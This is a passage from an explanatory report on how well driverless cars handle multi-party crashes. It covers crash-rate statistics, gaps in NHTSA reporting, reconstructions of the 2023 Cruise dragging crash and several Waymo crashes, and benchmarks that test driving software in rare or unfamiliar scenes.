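Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles through 2024. With no crashes in that distance, the 95% upper limit on the fatal crash rate is 3 ÷ 50 million, or 0.06 per million miles. The human rate on comparable roads was 0.022 per million miles, so Waymo's record is compatible with a fatal crash rate almost three times the human one. At the human rate, there would be about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crash in 50 million miles.

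The same formula gives the number of miles a fleet must drive without a given type of crash to support the claim that it avoids such crashes better than people do.

| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Secondary crash with an injury | 0.20 | 15 million |
| Fatal | 0.022 | 136 million |
| An invented type, once in a billion miles | 0.001 | 3 billion |

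Waymo has now driven twice the distance in the third row, but that row applies only to a fleet with no fatal crashes. With one fatal crash, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, which over 271.3 million miles is 0.017 per million, a little below the human rate. With two, it is 6.3 ÷ *n*, or 0.023, a little above the human rate. The comparison therefore depends on a single crash, and in most crashes with several parties the Waymo's driving is only one of many influences on whether somebody dies. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately and says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a significant difference.

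The estimate that Scanlon and colleagues cited, more than 10 billion miles, is much larger because small improvements are harder to prove. A fleet with a fatal crash rate 20% below the human rate would need about 100 fatal crashes before its margin of error shrank to 20%, and it would have to drive 5 to 6 billion miles to have that many.

The evidence is weaker for a particular kind of chain collision. Suppose people have the accident at the invented crossing once in a billion miles. If Waymo's fleet has never had one, its record rules out only rates higher than once in 90 million miles, which is still eleven times the human rate. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the fleet would need almost 14 more years without such a crash to show that it does better than people, although a growing fleet would need less time.

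By then the software would be different. Waymo's totals already combine every version since 2020. This increases statistical power, but the totals then describe an average of old and new systems. The formula also treats crashes as independent, although the cars in a fleet share the same faults.

Crash rates therefore can't settle Koopman's argument about the long tail. They provide strong evidence about events that happen to people every few million miles, moderate evidence about secondary crashes as a group, and almost no evidence about any single rare chain of events.

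### What is missing for other companies

The evidence so far concerns only Waymo, because it is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. The IIHS researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, including some with a human supervisor on board. Without the mileage, we can't tell from these counts which of the two had the lower crash rate.

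Avride, a smaller company, has 16 crashes and a recall on its record. Depending on how far its cars have driven, those crashes could mean that they are much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. If all 16 were serious enough for a police report, the cars would have to have driven about 4 million miles to match the IIHS rate for human drivers. If only 22% were, as in the IIHS sample, the distance would be about 0.9 million miles. The recall shows that something needed correcting, but it doesn't provide a crash rate.

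Tesla's record has another gap, because the company has redacted the narratives of its robotaxi crashes. The law firm Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) explains that, under the rule then in force, a company could claim confidentiality for the software version, for whether the car was within its operating conditions, and for the narrative. These details matter most in an accident with several parties. The other fields can show that a Tesla was in a crash and how badly someone was hurt, but an outsider usually needs the narrative to learn who hit whom, in what order, and whether the car was moving. Waymo's narratives contain redactions too, as do nearly all of those that Teoh and colleagues read.

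Even a fully completed reporting form can leave out important details of a chain collision. Until June 2025, the form had one airbag field for the automated car and one for its "crash partner", but none for a third vehicle. Waymo's staff identify airbag deployments in third vehicles by watching the car's video, which outside researchers don't have. The form also records only the worst injury, so a pile-up that injures six people can look the same as one that injures a single person. Some companies have also reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, and NHTSA is working with them to correct the records.

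Teoh and colleagues want the agency to require monthly mileage for each location, identify the main report for each crash, and ban fully redacted narratives. They also want it to record crash types the way its databases of human crashes do, because reading every narrative by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. Researchers could then calculate rates for every operator, but they would still have to examine secondary crashes one at a time to find out how many a better driver could have avoided.

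## What driverless cars did in documented multi-party crashes

Examining individual crashes is useful only if the accounts show whether the car had time and space to act, what it did, and how it behaved after the impact. Investigators have published all of this for a Cruise robotaxi that hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. For most of Waymo's multi-vehicle crashes, the public evidence is a paragraph the company wrote for NHTSA or a statement it gave to a local television station.

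### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets. Both set off when the light turned green. A pedestrian then stepped into the far crosswalk against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, apparently waving at oncoming traffic to let her through. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

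Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with much of Exponent's technical detail blacked out. The timeline below draws on Exponent's data and on Koopman's reconstruction from the two reports. Time zero is when the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
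|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The software's forecasts for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently | about 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
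| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software sends its first braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | braking |
| +1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It moves off again and drags her | up to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | The software detects a problem with a wheel and begins to stop | slowing |
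| +8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good | 0 |

The software had tracked the woman for 30 seconds before she stepped into that crosswalk, and it had correctly identified both her and the Nissan. The paths it forecast for them were consistent with a collision. But it used those forecasts only to check whether either would get in the robotaxi's way. It did not check whether they might hit each other, or whether the collision might throw someone into the robotaxi's lane.

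The robotaxi then lost track of her when she was in most danger, probably because a person tumbling over a car doesn't look or move like a pedestrian. It finally braked for an unidentified object in the road ahead. This kind of braking doesn't require knowing what the object is, but it came so late that it slowed the car by only half a mile per hour.

### How the car came to drag her

Cruise had programmed its cars to choose a response to a collision based partly on what they had hit and which part of the car was hit. A frontal impact with a pedestrian called for an emergency stop. A side impact counted as less severe, and the car could then pull over in the outermost lane.

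To locate the impact, the software used its most recent lidar-based estimates of where nearby objects were. Just before the impact, the woman was so close to the car that its body hid her from the lidar sensors, except for one raised leg bent out towards the next lane. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

The robotaxi braked to a stop, stayed still for a twentieth of a second, then started moving again to reach the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position. Exponent identified the misread impact as the root cause of this second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. Without either one of these errors, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

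A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never identified or tracked them. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). It might have gone much further, because Cruise had programmed it to travel up to 100 feet in such a manoeuvre, according to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. The car stopped early, which limited her injuries, because one wheel was spinning against her leg and the software mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a failed speed sensor.

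### Whether the robotaxi could have avoided her

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact to avoid it, which is when the woman landed in its lane. It concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. It also thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It estimated that people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that braking to a stop from that speed takes at least another 1.1 seconds. Even a driver at the fast end of that range would have needed 3.1 seconds to stop, and the Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did.

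Koopman points out that, by Exponent's figures, the car could have avoided her completely if it had responded as soon as she entered its lane. That standard is demanding because it leaves the software no time to detect her. The robotaxi took about half a second to respond, whereas Exponent allows a person 1.1 to 1.6 seconds even for a hazard they expect.

Braking sooner would still have greatly reduced the impact speed. Exponent accepted that earlier braking could have made the impact less severe but did not calculate by how much. If the car could brake at 7 m/s² and had started braking a tenth of a second after she landed, it would have hit her at about 8 mph instead of 18.6 mph. With a delay of two tenths of a second, it would have hit her at about 11 mph.

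Exponent's claim about reacting to the Nissan is harder to accept. The software had 2.1 seconds between that collision and the last useful moment to brake, and the robotaxi travelled about 23 metres between the two impacts. If it had braked gently (2 m/s²) as soon as the Nissan hit the pedestrian, it would have stopped after about 16 metres, well short of her. Exponent may have had reasons for its caution in the parts that Cruise blacked out, but on the published figures the robotaxi had enough time and space to stop. It continued because its software didn't treat a person struck in the next lane as a danger in its own lane.

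Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating earlier, from 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while the woman was walking across its lane. The car sped up because its software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived, but this left less time to react to anything unexpected. Koopman thinks the car may have broken a California rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must slow down. The rule also lets them "take any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian, so a breach is not certain.

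He also objects that Exponent changes its standard of comparison. Exponent judges the car as a capable machine when it relies on a confident prediction, but compares it with a human driver who couldn't have reacted in time when it fails to foresee the collision next to it. This criticism is fair, because companies promote these cars as reacting faster than human drivers.

The second half of the crash is not in dispute. Exponent accepted that an alert driver would have known something had hit the car and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman argues that the software should have waited for remote staff, who connected about five seconds after the impact, when the car was already dragging the woman. He says a car should not move after a collision until it has located every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone underneath it.

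Some Cruise employees thought it unrealistic to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and one called the idea an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that designers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable won't prevent similar accidents.

### The suspension and the recall

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Staff briefed several agencies that day by playing, or trying to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but they didn't mention it themselves. Poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing it. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive anyone and blamed poor leadership and bad judgement.

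California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars in the state, partly because of how the car had driven and partly because of what Cruise had failed to disclose. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles on 2 November. Its chief executive resigned, and the company later cut 24% of its workforce.

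The episode also shows a weakness in the federal crash data. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, which appeared only in the third, on 2 November. For a month, anyone who relied on those reports would have learned only that the car hit a woman after another driver knocked her into its path. A count of injured pedestrians would also have made Cruise look safe, since the company said she was the first its cars had injured in more than five million miles.

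### Waymo cars that other people's crashes reached

Several of Waymo's worst crashes happened while its car was stopped. Kusano and colleagues studied 56.7 million miles of driving and found two serious secondary crashes. In one of them, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo.

A similar crash happened in Phoenix on 16 November 2026, at about 11:15 a.m. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, Waymo says that a truck travelling at more than 80 mph on a 35 mph road hit one of its cars at a traffic light. The impact pushed that car into a second Waymo in the next lane and into the vehicle behind. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. Both Waymos had stopped before the crash, according to surveillance footage described in *Video shows crash with 2 Waymos in Arizona that injured 3*. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two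 Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, a register entry that summarises local coverage, reports that police said speed may have contributed but had no estimate of it. It also identifies the most seriously injured person as the driver of the vehicle that hit the first Waymo.

Waymo's figure of 80 mph for the truck's speed presumably came from its car's sensors, which would mean they detected the truck before the impact. The car may still have been unable to escape, because a truck at that speed covers 100 metres in less than three seconds and there were other vehicles beside and behind the Waymo.

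In another crash, a motorcyclist died after running into the back of an empty Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, at about 1:30 a.m. on 14 September 2025. The Waymo was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second after the collision, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove off. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) relays this account from Waymo through a local news outlet. *Data*, an Arizona news article about Waymo's safety record, gives the same sequence from the incident report and adds that the motorcyclist died in hospital. The car was apparently doing what the law requires. Neither article reports how hard it braked, which would help show whether the motorcyclist had a fair chance to stop.

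### Two red-light crashes with the key facts missing

The other serious crash in Kusano and colleagues' study began when a driver ran a red light. NHTSA's *Report 30270-6579* (2023), which contains Waymo's own account, appears to describe the same crash. One night in November 2023, a Waymo and another car were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco, and both started moving when it turned green. A car coming from the right ran its red light, hit the front of both vehicles, and then struck pedestrians standing on the pavement at the far corner.

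The Waymo was moving at 18 mph. The report doesn't mention braking or swerving, so the car may have responded too late or not at all, or Waymo may have left the response out. The car alongside, in the right-hand lane, could have hidden the driver who ran the light. Waymo's software avoided every red-light runner in the replayed fatal crashes, but the replays left out most of the surrounding traffic. Waymo (2025) attributes its low rate of intersection crashes largely to how well its cars respond to such drivers. This may well be true on average, but the San Francisco crash shows that the cars don't always avoid them.

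The closest match to the invented accident happened in Tempe early on 18 January 2026. FOX 10 Phoenix's *2 Waymo's involved in multi-vehicle collision in Tempe, suspected DUI driver arrested* reports, citing police, that a driver ran a red light and hit a second car crossing on green, pushing both cars into the sides of two Waymos. The second car's driver suffered life-threatening injuries, and its two passengers were also taken to hospital. One Waymo was empty, and the rider in the other reported no injuries.

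The published statements leave out whether the Waymos were moving. The wrecked cars slid northeast and hit the Waymos' left sides, so the Waymos could have been facing west, waiting at the red light that the first driver ignored, or driving north beside the second car. The crash tested the software only if they were driving, in which case it would be one of the most informative crashes on record.

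### A chain collision on a freeway

The clearest example of a Waymo responding to a collision between others is a February 2026 crash in Scottsdale, Arizona. The account, in NHTSA's *Report 30270-13955*, also comes from Waymo, and NHTSA publishes such reports without endorsing them.

The Waymo was travelling at 56 mph (90 km/h) in the rightmost lane of a freeway at 7:09 a.m., with a passenger on board. A car ahead and to the left slowed and began to change lanes. A second car hit that car from behind and pushed it across two lanes into the Waymo's path. The Waymo slowed and steered right, away from the sliding car, but the car still hit the Waymo's left side. The passenger complained of minor injuries, and an ambulance took the driver of the first car to hospital.

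Waymo gave no timings, but they can be roughly estimated. A car sliding sideways at 20 km/h crosses two lanes in about 1.3 seconds. In that time, a car at 56 mph travels 33 metres, and it needs about 45 metres to stop under hard braking. On these assumptions, the Waymo could not have stopped in time, and slowing while steering towards the edge of the road was a sensible response. This response may also have made the impact milder, since no airbags deployed in either car. An investigator would need the car's recorded speed and steering to tell whether an earlier response could have prevented the collision.

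The impact spun the Waymo round, and it came to rest across two lanes, facing the wrong way. Still driving itself, it then moved forward twice, trying to leave the freeway. As it moved, its front left corner hit an "Oversized Load" sign on a heavy truck that had stopped nearby.

### A crash that the car never touched

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the company had not cleared that car for freeways. Unable to continue, it stopped in the right lane about 30 metres beyond the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past, but after two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV tried to drive around the Waymo and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 4.5 metres onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to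 go to hospital.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes this crash in a review of all 78 reported crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 41 of them, the Waymo had clearly stopped when another vehicle hit it. Only two, presumably including the Scottsdale crash, began with a collision between other vehicles, one of which then hit a moving Waymo. Most of the Waymos' possible mistakes involved too much caution, such as stopping in a bad place.

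### After the impact

In Scottsdale in November 2025, a Waymo stayed still when it should have moved, the opposite of the Cruise robotaxi's mistake. A teenager got out while the car was travelling at 35 mph. It braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the car off. His foot was not broken. Understanding AI speculates that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move because of the Cruise crash.

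A simple rule such as "stay still after a collision" would have prevented the woman in San Francisco from being dragged, but it would have left the teenager trapped. On the freeway, it would have left a passenger in a car facing the wrong way across two lanes. The right choice depends on where people are in relation to the wheels, and neither the Cruise robotaxi nor the car in the teenager's accident responded correctly to where the person was. A remote worker with a good camera view could perhaps have solved either problem, so it matters how soon the car requests help and whether it waits for a response.

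A driverless car may have to deal with the aftermath of a crash it wasn't in. On 20 November 2026, a Waymo drove into an intersection in Phoenix where police were investigating a crash that had seriously injured two people. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* reported that the car went through the tape and got stuck. Waymo disputed this, saying an officer had put up the tape while the car was stopped, and the car inched forward only after the tape fell. In both accounts, an officer had to contact Waymo's support staff to get the car out.

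### The cases side by side

| Crash | Time and space to act | What the car did | After the impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | 2.9 s from the Nissan's collision, 0.78 s from her landing in the lane | Braked 0.25 s before impact | Stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet |
| Waymo, serious crash in the study by Kusano and colleagues | None evident, as it was stationary | Stood still | Not described |
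| Waymo, San Francisco, November 2023 | Unknown, view possibly blocked | Unknown | Towed away |
| Waymo, Tempe, September 2025 | Unclear, hit from behind | Yielded to a pedestrian | Not described |
| Waymo, US 101, October 2025 | More than two minutes | Stood in a freeway lane | No contact |
| Waymo, Tempe, January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Not described |
| Waymo, Scottsdale, February 2026 | Probably a second or two | Slowed and steered away | Moved twice and hit a sign |
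| Waymo, Phoenix, November 2026 | Little or none, as it was stationary with vehicles beside and behind it | Stood still | Towed away |

Crashes in which a driverless car was hit while waiting at a light provide almost no evidence of how well it can handle an emergency. Excluding those and the crashes where the car's movements are unknown, only the Cruise crash and the Scottsdale crash show how software responded to a collision between other road users. Cruise's software responded late, and Waymo's software responded sensibly in Scottsdale. Two crashes involving different companies, more than two years apart, don't establish how well driverless cars respond to such collisions.

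The two crashes suggest that the time after the impact deserves more attention than it gets. In both, the car hit something or harmed someone after it had first come to rest, and in the Cruise crash this was the most clearly avoidable part. Evidence about this phase is also the easiest to lose. The standard fields of the Scottsdale report cover the Waymo's speed before the crash, the airbags and whether the car was towed. The car's two later movements appear only in the narrative, which the company writes.

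### What reports and videos leave out

Documented successes are much harder to find than crashes, because a car that brakes in time produces no crash report. Waymo bases its claim about drivers who run red lights on statistics. Companies can publish video of their cars performing well, but they have little reason to publish the rest. The video that Cruise showed reporters in October 2023 stopped just before its own car hit the woman.

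An invented example shows how this distorts the picture. Two fleets each encounter 100 chain collisions, 20 of which no driver could avoid.

| | Good fleet | Poor fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable collisions that it avoids | 76 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Crashes that it reports | 24 | 60 |
| Share of reported crashes that were unavoidable | 83% | 33% |
| Successes available for videos | 76 | 40 |

Both companies could release ten impressive clips, so clips wouldn't show viewers which fleet was better. The number of crash reports isn't enough either, because the poor fleet would also report 24 crashes if it had encountered only 40 chain collisions. The share of crashes that were unavoidable is more useful. Understanding AI's review includes many crashes in which the Waymo was stationary. A good fleet would produce this pattern, so it counts somewhat in Waymo's favour. But a fleet that stops more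 often will also be hit more often while stopped, and the reports frequently omit the details needed to judge which crashes were avoidable.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. The method doesn't require mileage data and covers every company that files reports, but it can't measure crash rates. A larger share of secondary crashes, such as Waymo's, therefore doesn't show that a fleet handles them worse.

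Judgements of fault don't show whether a car responded well, since a blameless car may still have had better options. According to Boing Boing, the news outlet Arizona's Family reviewed 71 Waymo crashes in the Phoenix area and found that police did not blame the Waymo in 87% of them. The review also left out crashes in which a Waymo confused other drivers without being touched, although the journalists found at least one, in Chandler.

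Researchers mainly need to know how many crashes between other road users each fleet has encountered. Operators could find this out from their cars' recordings. If they logged every collision within, say, 50 metres of one of their cars, whether or not that car became involved, outsiders could count both the successes and the failures.

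## How performance in unfamiliar situations is measured, and what the tests find

Crash records provide little evidence about events that a fleet has encountered once or never, so researchers also test self-driving software on recorded and simulated scenes. Some tests measure how much worse the software performs on unfamiliar data, some measure whether it can detect that a scene is unfamiliar, and others measure how it drives in rare scenes. Good results on one kind of test don't guarantee good results on another, because a car could flag a scene as unfamiliar and still do the wrong thing, or drive through it safely without flagging it.

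### Familiar things in new combinations

The simplest measure compares the software's errors on data like its training set with its errors on data that differ in some chosen way:

performance drop = (error on shifted data − error on familiar data) ÷ error on familiar data

Testers can make a situation unfamiliar by changing the weather, the city or the cameras, but a chain collision is unfamiliar mainly because of how ordinary things combine. In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) tested new combinations using Waymo's public traffic recordings and a model that forecasts where road users will go. They described each road user's situation in two parts. The first covered its movement, its lane and any nearby signs or crossings. The second covered the surrounding traffic, including how fast others were approaching and whether they would reach the same point at about the same time. A clustering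 program sorted each part into 11 types, and the researchers kept some pairings out of the training data.

When both parts were familiar but the pairing was new, the model's forecasts were 5.0% worse than on familiar pairings. When at least one part was new, they were 14.7% worse. Changes to the model reduced these drops to 2.8% and 11.5%.

A drop of 5% is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that a model can apply some of what it knows to new arrangements. But the recordings show ordinary traffic and some close calls, so even the new pairings probably include few cars that another vehicle has knocked sideways. An average can also hide the most serious errors. If 99 forecasts out of 100 stay wrong by 1 metre and the last goes from 1 metre to 16, the average error rises by 15%, just as it would if every forecast became 15% worse. The single 16-metre error could put the car in somebody's path,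 whereas an extra 15 centimetres on every forecast would seldom matter.

When a model scores lower in unfamiliar situations, the cause can be hard to identify. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the same planning model on two datasets and tested it on difficult scenes. It scored 65 out of 100 after training on similar scenes and 53 after training on mostly routine driving. The researchers point out that the datasets also differ in their sensors and scoring methods, so unfamiliar events may explain only part of the 12-point gap.

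### Alarms for unfamiliar scenes

A car that can't handle a scene might still be safe if it detects this in time to slow down. Many detectors start from the confidence of a classifier, the part of the software that labels objects. The classifier gives each possible label a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share for one label = e^(score of that label) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

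Suppose an object scores 2.0 for vehicle, 1.0 for pedestrian and 0.1 for bicycle. The shares are 66%, 24% and 10%, so the confidence is 66%. A simple detector raises an alarm when confidence falls below a chosen threshold.

This works badly for some new objects because the formula has no share for "none of these". If a loose wheel scores 6 for pedestrian, 1 for vehicle and 0 for bicycle, the model's confidence that it is a pedestrian is 99%, even if the training data contained no loose wheels. Better detectors use the model's internal state or compare several models, but testers evaluate them all in much the same way. They mix familiar and novel images, give each one a suspicion score (100 minus the confidence, for example), and check how well the scores separate the two groups.

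The usual summary of a detector's performance is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen novel image has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose four familiar images score 5, 10, 20 and 40, and two novel ones score 30 and 60. The novel image has the higher score in seven of the eight novel-familiar pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.88.

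AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a car has to use a single one. Testers therefore also set the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the novel images and report what share of the familiar images then trigger an alarm. In the small example, catching both novel images requires a threshold of 30, which also flags one of the four familiar images, a false-alarm rate of 25%.

Neither measure depends on how common novel images are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel frames with a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would be a respectable test result. The detector would raise more than 500 false alarms for every correct one.

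| In 10,000 frames | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel frames | 1 | 0.95 |
| Familiar frames | 9,999 | about 500 |

The car gets about 526 false alarms for every true one. At ten frames a second, 10,000 frames take about 17 minutes, so the car gets a false alarm every two seconds. To produce only one false alarm for each true one, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, roughly 500 times lower than its current rate.

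Engineers can reduce the number of false alarms by requiring alarms in three frames in a row. If the frames were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.0125% while still catching 86% of novel events. The real improvement is smaller, because a wet road that looks odd in one frame will look odd in the next. Waiting for two more frames also takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres. False alarms do less harm if the car responds to each alarm mildly, such as by leaving more room ahead, than if it brakes hard.

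A detector that examines one image at a time may also miss a chain collision, because every frame may show normal cars on a normal street and only their movement between frames reveals that something is wrong. The check for failed forecasts that might have alerted the taxi at the invented crossing is better suited to this, but its developers would have to measure its false alarms in ordinary traffic too.

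### Recorded drives and worlds that respond

Researchers use two kinds of test to find out how software drives in rare scenes. In an open-loop test, the software receives a recording up to a certain moment and plans a path for the next few seconds. The testers compare this path with the one the recorded driver took. The other road users follow their recorded movements whatever the software plans. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows the plan, the simulated world responds, and the software plans again from wherever the car ends up.

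Closed-loop tests show how small errors build up. Suppose a planner drifts 10 centimetres to the left every second. A five-second open-loop test measures a deviation of half a metre, then starts the next scene from the recorded car's position. In a closed-loop test, the drift continues, and after 20 seconds the car is 2 metres off course and partly in the next lane. A closed-loop test also shows whether the software can recover. Gao and colleagues consider closed-loop results more meaningful than open-loop ones for this reason.

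A common open-loop measure, the average distance between the planned and recorded positions, can rank a dangerous path above a safe one. In one hypothetical case, a person is lying in the road 21 metres ahead of a car travelling at 36 km/h. The recorded driver brakes steadily and stops after 20 metres. One planner brakes slightly less and would stop after 22 metres, so it hits the person at about 8 km/h. Another brakes like the driver but moves into the empty lane to the left, 3.5 metres away. Over five seconds, the path that hits the person is on average 0.9 metres from the recorded one, and the safe path is 2.8 metres from it.

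Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, found a similar mismatch in real scenes. They took 151 difficult scenes from a public Waymo dataset and checked whether each planned path added a danger that the driver's recorded path did not. In their test, FluidTest, people compare the two paths over the same camera images. AI models then sort any added danger into one of 32 types based on California's driver handbook, and human reviewers decide the unclear cases.

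| Planner | Average distance from recorded path | Scenes with any added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

Poutine stayed closest to the recorded paths but added threats most often, so staying closer clearly did not make it safer. The average distances are all similar, though, and with 151 scenes the gap between VMA and RAP could easily be chance. The Waymo dataset's scores, which reflect human preferences, have a similar weakness, since 40% of the paths in the highest-scoring group still added a threat.

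Annotators marked anything that could plausibly become dangerous as a threat, so an added threat is not the same as a crash. About half of Poutine's threats were classed as poor driving quality. The labels also depend on expertise, because three researchers on the project agreed with each other much more than outside annotators did. The team also removed scenes where the next events were obviously uncertain, which makes the labels more reliable but excludes the uncertainty that is the main feature of a chain collision.

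Different planners tended to add threats in the same scenes. Their sets of problem scenes overlapped by 73%, compared with about 40% for random sets of the same size. If commercial systems share this pattern, we could not assume that two companies' cars would make different mistakes at the same accident.

### Scores in rare recorded scenes

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) presents a richer open-loop test, based on a dataset called KITScenes LongTail. The researchers spent two years recording 1,000 nine-second scenes in south-western Germany, looking for roadworks, closures, accidents, bad weather, darkness and fast overtaking. Of these scenes, 400 are for testing. The software receives the first four seconds of a scene and an instruction, such as to turn right, and plans the next five seconds. Its score depends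 mainly on which of three reference paths the plan most resembles.

| What the planned path resembles | Highest score |
|---|---|
| The recorded driver's path | 10 |
| The same manoeuvre at the wrong speed | 7 |
| A reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction | 4 |
| None of the reference paths | 3.5 |
| Leaving the road without crashing | 1 |
| A crash | 0 |

Jerky or winding paths lose up to two points in the first four rows, and a partial match also lowers the score.

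Three conventional models averaged between 2.7 and 3.5. Four driving models that write out reasons averaged 3.1 (AutoVLA), 3.9 (OneVL), 4.7 (Alpamayo 1.5) and 5.1 (Alpamayo 2). Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cope better with rare scenes, although AutoVLA did worse than two of the conventional models. The models also differ in size and training data, which could explain much of the gap. When the researchers removed the written reasoning (or, for OneVL, the internal reasoning that feeds its path), three of the four reasoning models scored higher and one scored lower, all by 0.16 or less.

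The team interprets an average of about 4 as a path that is safe but ignores the instruction, although four perfect paths and six crashes would also average 4. The medians are more informative. For five of the seven models, the median was exactly 3.5, the score for a path that resembles none of the references. Whether such a path was safe is unknown.

This matters particularly for accidents with several parties, because the crash references cover only collisions with the vehicle ahead and with fixed obstacles such as signs and buildings. A planned path that hit a pedestrian or a car sliding in from the side might match no reference and so score 3.5, while a path that left the road to avoid the collision could score 1.

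The scenes also add evidence that the paths these models plan often don't match their written reasoning. Each model's reasoning included four actions, one for steering and one for speed in each of two periods. Depending on the model, at least one of the four was missing from the planned path in 50% to 97% of scenes. The criterion is strict, since steering "slightly" instead of fully counts as a mismatch. On average, 50% to 77% of individual actions matched.

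Wagner and colleagues then had a simple vehicle model carry out each model's written plan instead of following the path it produced. Scores rose for eight of the ten models, so the written plan was often better than the path. Scores fell for both Alpamayo models, the two best planners in the test. An engineer therefore can't assume that either one will be the better guide in an emergency.

### Whether learning from reasons helps

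Huang and colleagues ran a more controlled test of reasoning. Their nuReasoning dataset contains 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from four American cities, with 1,000 clips kept private for testing. To select the clips, they had an AI model rate more than 100,000 candidates for difficulty, and human experts checked those with high ratings. The planning score works as follows:

score = collision avoidance × staying on the road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the recorded driver)

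Because the first two terms multiply everything else, good progress can't make up for a collision. But half of the remaining score depends on similarity to the recorded driver, so a safe manoeuvre that the driver didn't choose can lose up to 50 points out of 100.

The researchers trained several versions of one planner on the same clips. One version learned only from recorded paths and scored 65. Another also learned from descriptions of the scene, reasons for the driver's decision and judgements about alternative actions, and it scored 73. Neither wrote out reasoning during the test. Alpamayo 1.5, which had not trained on these clips, scored 50.

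Another version, which wrote out its reasons before planning, took 1.7 seconds per decision instead of 0.2, and scored 70.2 compared with 70.9 for a similar version that didn't write them. A car at 50 km/h travels 24 metres in 1.7 seconds and 3 metres in 0.2. Wagner and colleagues also saw small changes when they removed reasoning. Together, these results suggest that explanations are more useful in training than while driving. That would help in emergencies, which leave no time to write anything, though the evidence comes from open-loop tests.

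### Rare scenes in a simulator

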